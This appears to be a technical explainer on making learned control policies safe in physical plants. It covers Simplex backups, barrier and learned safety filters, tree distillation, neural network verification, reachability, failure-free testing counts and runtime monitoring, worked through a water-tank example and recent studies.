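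The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the plant safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting there, keeps the plant in recoverable states from then on. With the tank policy u = −0.15 h as the backup and disturbances of up to 0.5, every level between −5 and +5 is recoverable. At a level of 4, the module can therefore accept any command up to 0.7, because the next level will then be at most 3.8 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 5. It replaces any higher command with the backup's command of −0.6.

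The table compares the command that reaches the valve at this level under each design, assuming disturbances of up to 0.5 and no limit on valve speed. The barrier filter uses α = 0.5, and the predictive filter uses the tank policy to plan its way back.

| Proposed command | Barrier filter | Predictive filter | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

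Simplex intervenes late but abruptly. If the policy keeps outputting 1.2 and there is no disturbance, the barrier filter holds the level at 4 with the valve steady at 0.2. Under Simplex, the backup lowers the level to 3.2, the module accepts 1.2 again, the level rises to 4.24, and the backup takes over again. The valve swings by almost 2 points nearly every minute. An engineer can prevent this by keeping the backup active until the level has fallen well below the switching point.

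The backup can be simple enough to verify because it does not have to do the policy's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts designs that rely on a verified backup with designs that simulate an unverified backup at every step and store the latest safe trajectory. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that the second design is enough to ensure safety. In their case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

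### Filtering a random policy

A filter can make a stochastic policy satisfy a hard constraint because it checks every sampled action. The earlier tank policy, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, spent about 4 minutes a day outside its limits. With the barrier filter, it would spend none if the model is right. Unlike truncation, the filter imposes a bound that depends on the tank level. With disturbances of up to 0.5, the upper bound is 2.0 at the set-point and 0.2 at a level of 4.

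The filter does little to reduce valve wear or hard-to-explain commands, because small noise near the set-point almost never reaches the cap. It also lowers the policy's average command near the limit, as redrawing unsafe commands did in the earlier MPC example.

A safety filter does not make a poor policy perform well. A policy that outputs 1.2 every minute leaves the tank at a level of 4 indefinitely, which is within the limits but far from the set-point. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) cites several analyses of barrier filters that create unwanted resting points or endless cycles. For example, a robot whose target lies directly behind an obstacle may stop in front of the obstacle and stay there.

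### Tests with models of the plant

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) built an influential early filter for plants without an engineer's model. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task to predict how each action changes a safety reading over one step. The prediction is linear in the action, so the correction has a closed formula like the one for the two valves. The formula assumes that at most one limit constrains the action at a time.

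This safety layer was tested on four simulated tasks, which involved steering a ball or a spaceship inside walls, with ten training runs per task. The policies never hit a wall, even during training. Penalties in the reward failed to prevent collisions at all six margin sizes tested. The layer succeeded partly because its limits had slack. In the ball tasks, it began correcting actions a tenth of the region's width before the wall, which left room for prediction errors and momentum.

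In July 2026, Muraccioli and colleagues tested their barrier filter on a physical robot arm with an off-the-shelf policy. The filter made no measurable difference to normal movements. From an unfamiliar starting position, the policy without the filter drove a joint past its limit and triggered the arm's safety shutdown, which the filter prevented.

The harder test used a walking humanoid with 19 joints and a policy already trained to stay within some of the robot's limits. In runs of about a minute, the policy alone exceeded the limits 10.04 times per second, and the better of two filter versions reduced this to 0.80. However, 8.97 of those 10.04 violations were excessive torques, which a simple cap on each motor's torque would also have removed. Violations of the speed limits fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and with the other version they rose to 1.32.

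Simulation gives clearer evidence that the filter does more than cap torques. When Muraccioli and colleagues commanded the humanoid to walk fast using the policy alone, every run ended with the robot exceeding a joint limit or colliding with itself, after a median of 2.59 seconds. Capping the torques did not help. The filter prevented these violations and extended the median run to about 3 seconds, but the robot then fell over. The constraints covered joints, torques and collisions, but not balance.

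### Learned filters

Engineers often have no usable formula for the safe set of a complex machine. A learned filter estimates the set from data, typically using a neural network called a safety critic. The critic predicts the worst violation that will follow an action if the machine behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, published in October, train a second network to correct actions with the critic's help. It learns to minimise

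‖a − a_proposed‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

where Q is the predicted worst violation, δ a safety margin and λ a large weight. If some action is predicted to be safe, the network learns to choose one close to the proposal. If none is, the weight on Q pushes it towards the action with the least predicted harm. In the tank during an unavoidable surge, that would mean closing the inlet as far as it goes.

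Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to stay out of regions representing people. In half of the tests, the robot was also pushed at the start. Each row of the table covers 4,096 runs per task. The barrier filters use a simplified model of the robot. With a gain of 0, they allow no movement towards the regions.

| Filter | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return |
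|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

Any of these filters is much safer than none. FAITH's advantage over a well-tuned barrier filter is small. In the walking task, FAITH had about 2 unsafe runs and the barrier filter had 12, with almost the same return. After a hard push, FAITH lets the robot lose its balance and fall away from the person, which explains its low return there. The team also showed this on a real humanoid but did not measure how often it worked. FAITH has no formal guarantee, because both networks only approximate what they are meant to compute.

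One response to such errors is to measure them during operation. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, published in April, use a critic that gives higher values to safer actions and switch to a learned backup when the value is too low. After each step, their method, ACoFi, compares the predicted value with an updated one based on the new observation. It then sets its safety margin from the record of past overestimates. A setting α_t determines how cautious the margin is, with lower values giving a larger margin:

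α_{t+1} = α_t + 0.05 (0.2 − error)

The error is 1 if the last overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Each error lowers α_t by 0.04 and each correct step raises it by 0.01, so in the long run at most about one step in five can be an error. This limits how often the margin fails but not by how much, and it doesn't certify the backup, so it is far too weak for a tank that must never overflow.

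In simulation, ACoFi improved on a fixed threshold. On a driving task with camera images, averaged over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, the policy alone spent 287 steps per run in states the critic rated unsafe. A fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and ACoFi with the setting above reduced it to 36. The car also reached far fewer goals with either filter, averaging 1.16 per run with the fixed threshold and 1.20 with ACoFi, compared with 5.92 without a filter. Because the critic also determined which steps counted as unsafe, these figures do not show how many real collisions the filters prevented.

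*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides better hardware evidence. A robot hand moved four kinds of objects through 4,800 target positions in 13.3 hours. A learned filter made small corrections to the finger commands to prevent drops. With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, the hand dropped it 16 times in 1,200 attempts without the filter and 4 times in 1,200 with it, but the share of targets reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. In simulation with one of the objects, the hand reached 91.3% of targets with small corrections and 79.3% with a filter that switched abruptly. The switching filter also allowed more drops.

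### Correcting a chemical reactor by predicted cost

Some action corrections reduce a predicted error instead of enforcing a limit. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated polymerisation reactor in which a controller sets the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. They trained policies only on recorded runs of conventional controllers. They also trained a separate neural network to predict the combined error in polymer concentration and temperature for a given action. At each step, the method shifts the policy's action slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted error.

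The network is convex in the action, so for any given state, following the slope of the predicted cost cannot end in a false minimum. This restriction raised the average prediction error to 2.20, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network, but it improved control. The ordinary network's slopes were weak and unsteady, and for the coolant they often pointed the opposite way. Dalal and colleagues similarly found that training data which improved their model's accuracy made the safety layer perform worse. Engineers should therefore judge a filter's model by its corrections as well as its prediction error.

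Durkin and colleagues scored each policy on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 the best. Across three operating scenarios, the correction raised the score of a policy that imitates the records from 39.5 to 71.3. The score of a stronger policy, trained with reinforcement learning, barely changed, rising from 92.0 to 92.3. In the start-up scenario, the reinforcement learning policy's average score fell slightly, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

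The simulated reactor goes into thermal runaway at about 365 kelvin, and the method does not prevent actions that lead to it. The correction only makes large errors less likely, and it introduced some overshoot for the imitating policy. A plant would still need its interlocks and a filter with an explicit temperature limit.

### How filters fail

Sometimes no command within the actuator's limits satisfies the filter's safety condition. Suppose the tank's valve can change the level by at most 0.75 a minute and disturbances can reach 1.5. At a level of 4, the barrier condition requires a command of −0.8 or lower, which the valve cannot deliver. Muraccioli and colleagues met this problem in simulation on uneven ground, with infeasibility rates of about 5% and 11% for the two versions of their filter. They either damped the joints or returned to the policy with capped torques until a solution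 existed again, but neither fallback carries the filter's guarantee.

Such conflicts are better found in advance. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for whether a permitted command exists throughout a region. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) builds a barrier function from a set of states that the available actuators can keep the plant inside. No such set exists within the limits for the tank in the example, so the tank needs a larger valve or smaller disturbances.

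A filter that works correctly can still allow an unsafe action if it receives the wrong state. If the tank's sensor reads 0.5 too low, a policy that pushes against the cap can raise the true level to 5.45. Adding 0.5 to the reading prevents this, but when the sensor shows 4, it lowers the cap from 0.2 to about −0.03. A one-minute delay in the readings is worse, because the same policy can then raise the level from the set-point to just over 6 in three minutes. Both results assume a steady disturbance of 0.5, which the filter already allows for.

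When Chuang and colleagues' robot hand relied on its wrist camera instead of motion capture, the filter reduced drops of a wineglass only from 51 to 40 in 300 attempts. The camera system's estimates of the glass's position were occasionally far off. Its estimates for a knife were also occasionally far off, yet the filter reduced drops of the knife from 22 to 4, so poor estimates do not always make a filter ineffective.

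Model errors also use up the margin. If the tank's valve passes half the expected flow, the level can again reach about 5.45. If the valve is wired backwards, the filter's correction pushes the level towards the limit. The weight in the humanoid's official model was off by more than 8 kilograms, and Muraccioli and colleagues partly compensated by estimating the unexplained forces during operation. They also show that if the remaining unmodelled accelerations never exceed δ, a joint can exceed its speed limit by at most δ/λ. With δ = 5 and λ = 10, that is 0.5 radians per second. This is consistent with speed violations remaining on the real robot but not in simulation.

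The filter also has to finish within each control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex protects a plant only if the decision module and the backup run in every cycle, so a crash in either removes the protection. Suppose the tank's valve holds its last command of 0.2 when the filter misses a cycle, and disturbances stay at 0.5. Starting from 4, the level reaches 4.5 after the last filtered command, 4.98 after one missed cycle and 5.43 after two. Muraccioli and colleagues' filter averaged about 0.35 milliseconds, well within its 2.5-millisecond cycle. Wabersich and colleagues offer a faster learned approximation for tight deadlines, but their guarantee covers only the exact calculation.

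### Training with the filter in place

Developers can add a filter to a finished policy or train the policy with the filter in place from the start. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so in theory the policy can still learn the best safe behavior when trained with one. The filter also keeps exploration within the limits. During training, the learner treats the filter as part of the plant. Zhang and colleagues calculate the policy's update from the proposed action, before filtering, which avoids the earlier problem of random draws piling up exactly on a limit.

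Experiments mostly favour training with the filter. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards, the return on a simulated driving task fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated four-legged robots racing to reach each other's end of a small field, where a collision, a fall or leaving the field lost the game. A policy trained behind a learned filter won 76.5% of games. Adding the same filter to four other policies after training raised their share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. Those policies kept proposing unsafe actions, and the constant corrections disrupted their play. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut the win rate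 of the best of these policies from 68.1% to 46.0% without making it safer.

Chuang and colleagues' robot hand is a counterexample. They froze the policy and trained the filter on top of it in about four hours, and the success rate fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Retraining the policy would have taken more than a day per object. A filter added after training seems to work well when the policy is already good and needs only small corrections. It also lets engineers change the limits without retraining, an advantage that Muraccioli and colleagues emphasise.

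A policy trained behind a filter may come to depend on it. At a level of 4 with a cap of 0.7, proposals of 0.7, 1.2 and 3 have the same effect on the tank and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour 0.7. If someone later switches the filter off, a proposal of 3 reaches the valve. However, Dalal and colleagues observed that their safety layer intervened less as training went on, because the policy learned the avoiding manoeuvres itself. Developers can encourage this with a small penalty on the size of each correction, and can measure the remaining dependence by running the policy in a simulator with the filter off.

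## Checking a policy before it runs

A safety filter catches bad commands as they occur, but it is better to find a bad policy before it reaches the plant. An engineer can read the policy, prove properties of it or test it repeatedly. Reading works only if the policy is small enough to follow, a proof depends on a model of the plant, and tests can miss rare failures.

### Policies that people can read

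The tank policy u = −0.15 h is about as readable as a controller can be, because one number gives the direction and strength of its response at every level. A PID rule has three such numbers. Other readable forms include formulas, short programs and decision trees, which reach a command through a series of yes/no questions. A tree for the tank might be:

- If the level is more than 1 point high, command −0.5.
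- If it is more than 1 point low, command +0.5.
- Otherwise, command 0.

No form of policy is clearly the easiest to read. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, cite user studies in which people understood trees more easily than equations, but also the objection that a compact neural network can be easier to read in full than a very deep tree. They produced about 40,000 small policies and used the time a computer takes to work out one action and the length of the whole policy written as a program as stand-ins for human effort. No form gave the best trade-off between readability and performance on every task. A small network did best on a simulated moon lander, and a tree did best on the video game Pong. In a game with 180 state variables, none of the small policies reached the target score. The number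 of state variables was the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be, so plants with many sensors may need policies that are hard to read.

### Distilling a network into a tree

Good trees are hard to train directly, so developers usually train a neural network and then copy its behaviour into a tree. This is called distillation. An influential early method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

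1. Train a network policy, along with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards.
2. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it chooses.
3. Weight each state by the Q value of the network's own action minus the lowest Q value of any action.
4. Draw a training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
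5. Run the tree, label the states it visits with the actions the network would have chosen, add them to the data and return to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The weights make the tree most accurate in states where a wrong command would reduce the return most. Suppose the best and worst commands lead to returns of −20 and −100 near the tank's rim, but −2 and −4 near the set-point. The weights are then 80 and 2, so the state near the rim is 40 times as likely to be drawn. Step 5 is needed because the tree's mistakes take the plant into states that it never reaches under the network's control.

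In Pong with seven state variables, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (questions and final answers) for a perfect score, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967. In cart-pole, a standard test of balancing a pole on a moving cart, three nodes were enough. A simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes, too many to read in practice, and the tree still scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189). Smaller trees are sometimes possible. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports pruning a cart-pole tree from eight final answers to six without losing performance.

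How much of a network's performance a distilled tree keeps depends on the task. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, November 2026) distilled networks for two Atari games and the moon lander. The trees kept nearly all of the return in the games, but only 82%, 55% and 46% on the moon lander, depending on how the network had been trained. The tree that kept 46% chose the same action as its network in 78% of states. A logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of the inputs into probabilities for each action, agreed in only 73% of states but earned almost twice the network's return. The rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure of a distilled policy, because a few disagreements can decide the outcome. *ReShap* also trains only on states that the network visits, without VIPER's weights or its fifth step. Kohler and colleagues found that methods which skip the fifth step generally do worse.

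There is less evidence on whether people can predict what such a policy will do. Qian and colleagues showed 50 people a tree and several game states, asked which action the tree would choose, and concluded that the policy remained comprehensible. However, the participants could see the tree, so they could answer correctly by following a path through it without understanding the game. The tree tested numbers that a network had extracted from the screen, such as whether feature 13 was above 0.81. A tree that uses temperatures and levels would mean more to an operator, but the operator would also need to anticipate its commands without consulting it.

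### Readable policies that fail

A readable policy can still be unsafe. The rule u = −2 h is as easy to read as the original tank policy, but it multiplies the deviation by −1.05 each minute, so the level swings more and more widely. The flaw in the three-answer tree is harder to spot. Under a steady extra feed of 1 point a minute, its strongest command is too weak to stop the level climbing towards 10, whereas the original policy would hold it at 5.

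Bastani and colleagues found a similar flaw in a 31-node tree that played a simplified Pong perfectly in tests. They wrote "the ball starts in the upper half and later gets past the paddle" as a formula and gave it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Z3 found a case where the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle moved back and forth and missed it. The original network did not fail in this case, though it may have had other faults that nobody could check for. Because the tree was small, the team could find the bad decision and add a question at the top that led to a safer action. They then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

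A cart-pole tree with a perfect score also turned out to be unstable, as did the network it came from. The reward only required the pole to stay up, not to settle. In both examples, reading the tree did not reveal the fault, but the tree was simple enough to check and, in Pong, to repair.

### A proof for the tank

Suppose disturbances never exceed 0.5 in either direction. The original tank policy then gives

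|h(k+1)| ≤ 0.8 |h(k)| + 0.5

If the level is within 2.5 points of the set-point, it will be within 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 a minute later, and so on forever. The number comes from solving r = 0.8 r + 0.5, which gives

r = 0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5

A level that starts outside this band approaches it, because any excess over 2.5 shrinks by at least a fifth each minute. A level that starts 5 points high is at most 2.77 points high after ten minutes. No smaller band would work, since a steady disturbance of 0.5 brings the level up to 2.5.

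Action noise truncated at 0.4 widens the band to (0.5 + 0.4)/0.2 = 4.5. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so there is no such band for it.

The same reasoning works for a tree if each answer is checked separately. In the three-answer tree, if the level is within 1 point of the set-point, the next level is within 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 points. If the level is h points above the set-point, with h greater than 1, the command of −0.5 cancels the worst disturbance, so the next level is at most 0.95h points above it. The tree therefore keeps the level within 1.45 points of the set-point, a narrower band than the original policy's, even though it fails under disturbances of 1.

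### Bounds through a neural network

A neural network may have thousands of units, too many to check by hand. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The tank policy can be written as a network with two such units:

u = −0.15 ReLU(h) + 0.15 ReLU(−h)

Suppose a program has to prove that levels within ±2.5 stay within ±2.5. The simplest method computes a range for each quantity separately. Each unit outputs between 0 and 2.5, so the command lies between −0.375 and 0.375, and the method's upper bound on the next level is 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 3.25. The proof fails although the property is true, because the method does not account for a high level always producing a negative command.

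Linear bound propagation keeps this connection by bounding each unit between two straight lines. Over this range, ReLU(h) lies between 0.5h and 0.5h + 1.25, and ReLU(−h) lies between −0.5h and −0.5h + 1.25. Together these give

u ≤ −0.15 h + 0.1875

so the next level is at most 2.69. A verifier can close the remaining gap by adjusting the lines. ReLU(h) is also never less than h, and using that line instead brings the bound down to exactly 2.5. Otherwise, the verifier can split the problem at h = 0, because both units are exactly linear on each side. This splitting is called branch and bound. A large network may need a great many splits, although graphics processors can check many cases at once.

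Verifiers compete each year on a shared set of problems. In July 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how much the problems differ.

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit |
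|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 90 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The last row does not show that a controller with 138 million parameters could be verified, because an image proof covers small changes to one picture, while the safety certificates have to hold for every state in a region. Even for small distilled controllers, Kohler and colleagues found that proof times grew roughly exponentially with network size.

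Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues found that two established tools gave 94 and 58 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition's winner gave one such result, and the runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave none. An engineer who relies on a proof should therefore repeat it with a different tool. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a real controller rounds its numbers, so a property should hold with some margin.

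### Reachable sets over many steps

Reachability analysis calculates every state the plant could be in after each step. If the tank level starts within 1 point of its set-point and disturbances stay within 0.5, the level will be within 1.3 points of the set-point after one minute, 1.54 after two and 1.73 after three. If the calculated bounds are loose, the error grows at every step. For example, when the analysis treats the level and the command as separate ranges, a band of 2.5 grows to 3.25, 4.08, 4.98 and 5.98 over four minutes. The calculated band passes the limit in the fourth minute, although the real level never leaves the original band.

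Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett reduce this growth in *Closing the Loop* (September 2026) by passing linear bounds through the network and a nonlinear plant together over several steps. The table compares their tool CLIPPER with CORA, its strongest competitor, on the eight benchmark tasks whose safety requirements hold.

| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER (seconds) | CORA (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
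| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Oscillating cart | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | No proof |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation, version 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Navigation, version 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

None of the six tools in the comparison verified the quadrotor or the docking task. The number of state variables only partly explains the difficulty, since docking has only four, yet CLIPPER calculated the reachable sets of a 12-variable aircraft over 20 steps in 14.6 seconds. A tool may fail to verify a safe policy because its bounds are too loose. A proof covers only the chosen number of steps, and in these tests it applied to a step-by-step approximation of continuous motion.

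### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function can show what happens after any number of steps. It assigns each state a number V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every step. For the tank without disturbances, V = h² works because each minute multiplies it by 0.64, so the level must approach the set-point. With disturbances of up to 0.5, V is certain to fall only while the level is more than 2.5 points from the set-point, which gives the same band as before.

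For a nonlinear plant, someone has to find a suitable V and the region where it keeps falling. Bastani and colleagues did this for a decision tree that balances a cart-pole, with a linear formula at each leaf. They chose V using a linear approximation of the plant, then searched for the largest region in which V fell under a more accurate polynomial approximation. The calculation took 3.9 seconds and covered all states in which each of the four variables was within 0.03 of its target. Checking states one small patch at a time is much slower, because the number of patches grows exponentially with the number of variables. After ten minutes, that method had covered a region 10⁻¹⁵ times as large.

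Developers can also train V as a neural network alongside the policy and then give both to a verifier, as in the competition's drone problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a new technique in α,β-CROWN that can cut the running time of such proofs by more than half. In the drone problem, a small network also replaces the drone's equations of motion, so the verifier handles only ReLU units. The proof is about that network and applies to the drone itself only if someone can bound the difference between the two. The competition's safety certificates resemble the barrier functions used in safety filters, and verifiers check them in a similar way.

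### Counting failure-free trials

Testing needs no formula for the policy or the plant. If a policy fails in a share p of trials, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, an engineer needs enough trials that a policy with failure rate p would pass them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

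Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below p takes about 3/p independent trials without a failure, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a failure rate below 1%, that is about 300 trials. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4.7/p. Fifty straight wins at Pong would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, so a policy can easily win every test game and still lose in some situations.

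Low failure rates take a very long time to demonstrate by testing alone. Supporting HSE's figure of one failure in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of testing without a failure.

Trials must resemble the conditions the plant will operate in. Repeating an identical scenario with a deterministic policy gives no new information, so engineers have to vary the starting state and the disturbances. If they retrain the policy after a failure, they have to restart the count of trials, preferably with new scenarios, because retraining may have tuned the policy to pass the old ones.

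### Errors in the simulator

Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable. A thousand copies of a simulator, each running a thousand times faster than the plant, would get through 300,000 hours in 18 minutes. But the 3/p rule then applies to the simulated failure rate. The real rate can be higher:

p_real ≤ p_sim + δ

where δ is the share of scenarios in which the simulated plant stays safe but the real one fails. If δ is 1%, even a billion simulated trials cannot show that the real failure rate is below 1%. Small modelling errors can matter a great deal. If the real valve passes only half the expected flow, Gaussian disturbances of standard deviation 1 keep the real tank outside its limits for about 22 minutes a day, instead of the 4 in simulation.

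An engineer can estimate δ by running the same scenarios on the simulator and the plant. But showing that δ is below 1% takes about 300 real trials without a mismatch of the kind δ measures, and that many successful real trials would show, without a simulator, that the failure rate is below 1%. Simulation can still find failures with little effort, including some that would be too dangerous to provoke on the plant.

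A few measurements that support a proof can cover far more situations than the same number of trial runs. If tests establish that the valve passes between half and all of the expected flow, the tank's factor of 0.8 can rise to at most 0.875. With evidence that disturbances stay below 0.5, the guaranteed band is then 0.5/(1 − 0.875) = 4 points, compared with 2.5 at the expected flow.

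## Monitoring a running policy so that operators can check it

Proofs and tests rest on assumptions about the plant, such as that disturbances never exceed 0.5. Valves wear and sensors drift, so those assumptions need checking while the policy runs. A monitor compares the behavior of the policy and the plant with what engineers expect, and raises an alarm or triggers a handover when the difference is too large. Unlike a safety filter, it does not correct individual commands.

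### What to watch

The table gives a rule for each of five signals, using the tank with disturbances of up to 0.5.

| Signal | Statistic | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Level and command | Level beyond ±4 or command beyond ±0.75 |
| Response | e = h(k+1) − 0.95 h(k) − u(k) | e beyond ±0.5 |
| Familiarity | Distance from the training data | Above the largest distance in a fault-free trial |
| Sensor health | Difference between two level sensors, each accurate to 0.1 | Above 0.2, or five identical readings in a row |
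| Filter activity | Interventions per hour | Eight or more, if two is normal |

The response error e is the gap between the level the model predicts and the level the sensor measures. At a level of 4, the policy commands −0.6 and the model predicts 3.2, so the next reading should lie between 2.7 and 3.7. If the reading is 3.9, the error is 0.7, which means that either a disturbance has exceeded its bound or the equipment is not responding as modeled. In both cases, the earlier proof that the level stays within 2.5 points no longer applies.

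This check misses some faults. If the valve sticks in its normal position, then at a level of 1 the missing command is only 0.15, which is well within the range of ordinary disturbances. If the sensor freezes at the set-point, the model predicts no change and the error stays at zero, so sensor health needs its own rule. Sensor inaccuracy also raises the threshold, because with readings accurate to 0.1, the error can reach almost 0.7 without any fault.

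Complex machines rarely have such a simple formula. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated runs of a humanoid robot to give a likely range for each sensor reading. The monitor raises an alarm if any single reading is far less likely than the least likely one in a fault-free calibration run, or if the readings are unusual on average. Judging the readings separately improved the detection score by 14.3%, because many faults affect only a few readings.

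The usual measure of distance from the training data is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the readings normally vary together. For two readings x and y, scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with correlation ρ, it is

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose x is the tank's level, y is its outflow, and ρ is 0.9 because a fuller tank drains faster. If both are 2 standard deviations high, D is about 2. If the level is 2 standard deviations high and the outflow is 2 standard deviations low, D is about 9. Each reading alone is unremarkable, but together they may mean that the drain is blocked. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses this distance to decide when a particle accelerator should switch from a learned policy to a fallback controller. However, unfamiliar states are not always dangerous,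 and a policy can also fail in familiar ones.

A rising number of filter interventions can show that a policy no longer suits the plant, even while the filter keeps the level within its limits. If the filter normally intervenes twice an hour on average, and the interventions are independent, eight or more in an hour would happen by chance about once in 38 days. Real interventions tend to come in bursts, so engineers should set this threshold from a trial run.

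### Recomputing the command

A deterministic policy allows a much more precise test of the computer that runs it. A second computer with a copy of the policy receives the same reading and recalculates the command. If it gets −0.6 at a level of 4 but the main computer sent −0.5, there is a fault, such as a corrupted parameter, an out-of-date reading or tampering. One command is enough to reveal the fault, and the test needs no assumptions about disturbances. As with replaying an incident, both computers need identical inputs and repeatable arithmetic.

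Now suppose the policy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A command of −0.5 is then only half a standard deviation from the mean and proves nothing. The second computer can only average the differences over many steps. To detect a constant shift of 0.1 with 90% probability, and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it needs

n = [(3.09 + 1.28) / 0.5]² ≈ 77

commands, or more than an hour. A shift of 0.02 would take about 32 hours. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with robot policies that sample from several possible actions, because their commands can vary greatly from one step to the next even when nothing is wrong.

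If the two computers share their random draws, operators can again check whether their commands match exactly. When both computers derive each draw from the same secret seed and the step number, they should produce the same command, and missing a step does not leave them permanently out of sync.

Recomputation checks only the calculation, so it cannot detect a bad policy or a false reading that both copies of the policy receive. The response check covers the valve and the plant, and it works equally well for a stochastic policy because it uses the command actually sent. Using both checks helps locate a fault. If the commands match but the response error is large, the cause is outside the policy's computer.

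### False alarms

The disturbance bound gives the response check a threshold that a healthy plant never crosses. Most signals have no such bound. If a signal is Gaussian and its threshold is three standard deviations, a check every minute gives about four false alarms a day, and five such signals give about 19. If a real fault occurs once a month, the operator of those five signals sees nearly 600 false alarms for each real one. For this reason, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, advises plant owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives.

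Requiring two threshold crossings in a row would reduce the 19 false alarms a day to one in about 19 days, but would delay alarms by a minute. The reduction assumes that successive errors are independent, but slow disturbances make consecutive false alarms more common.

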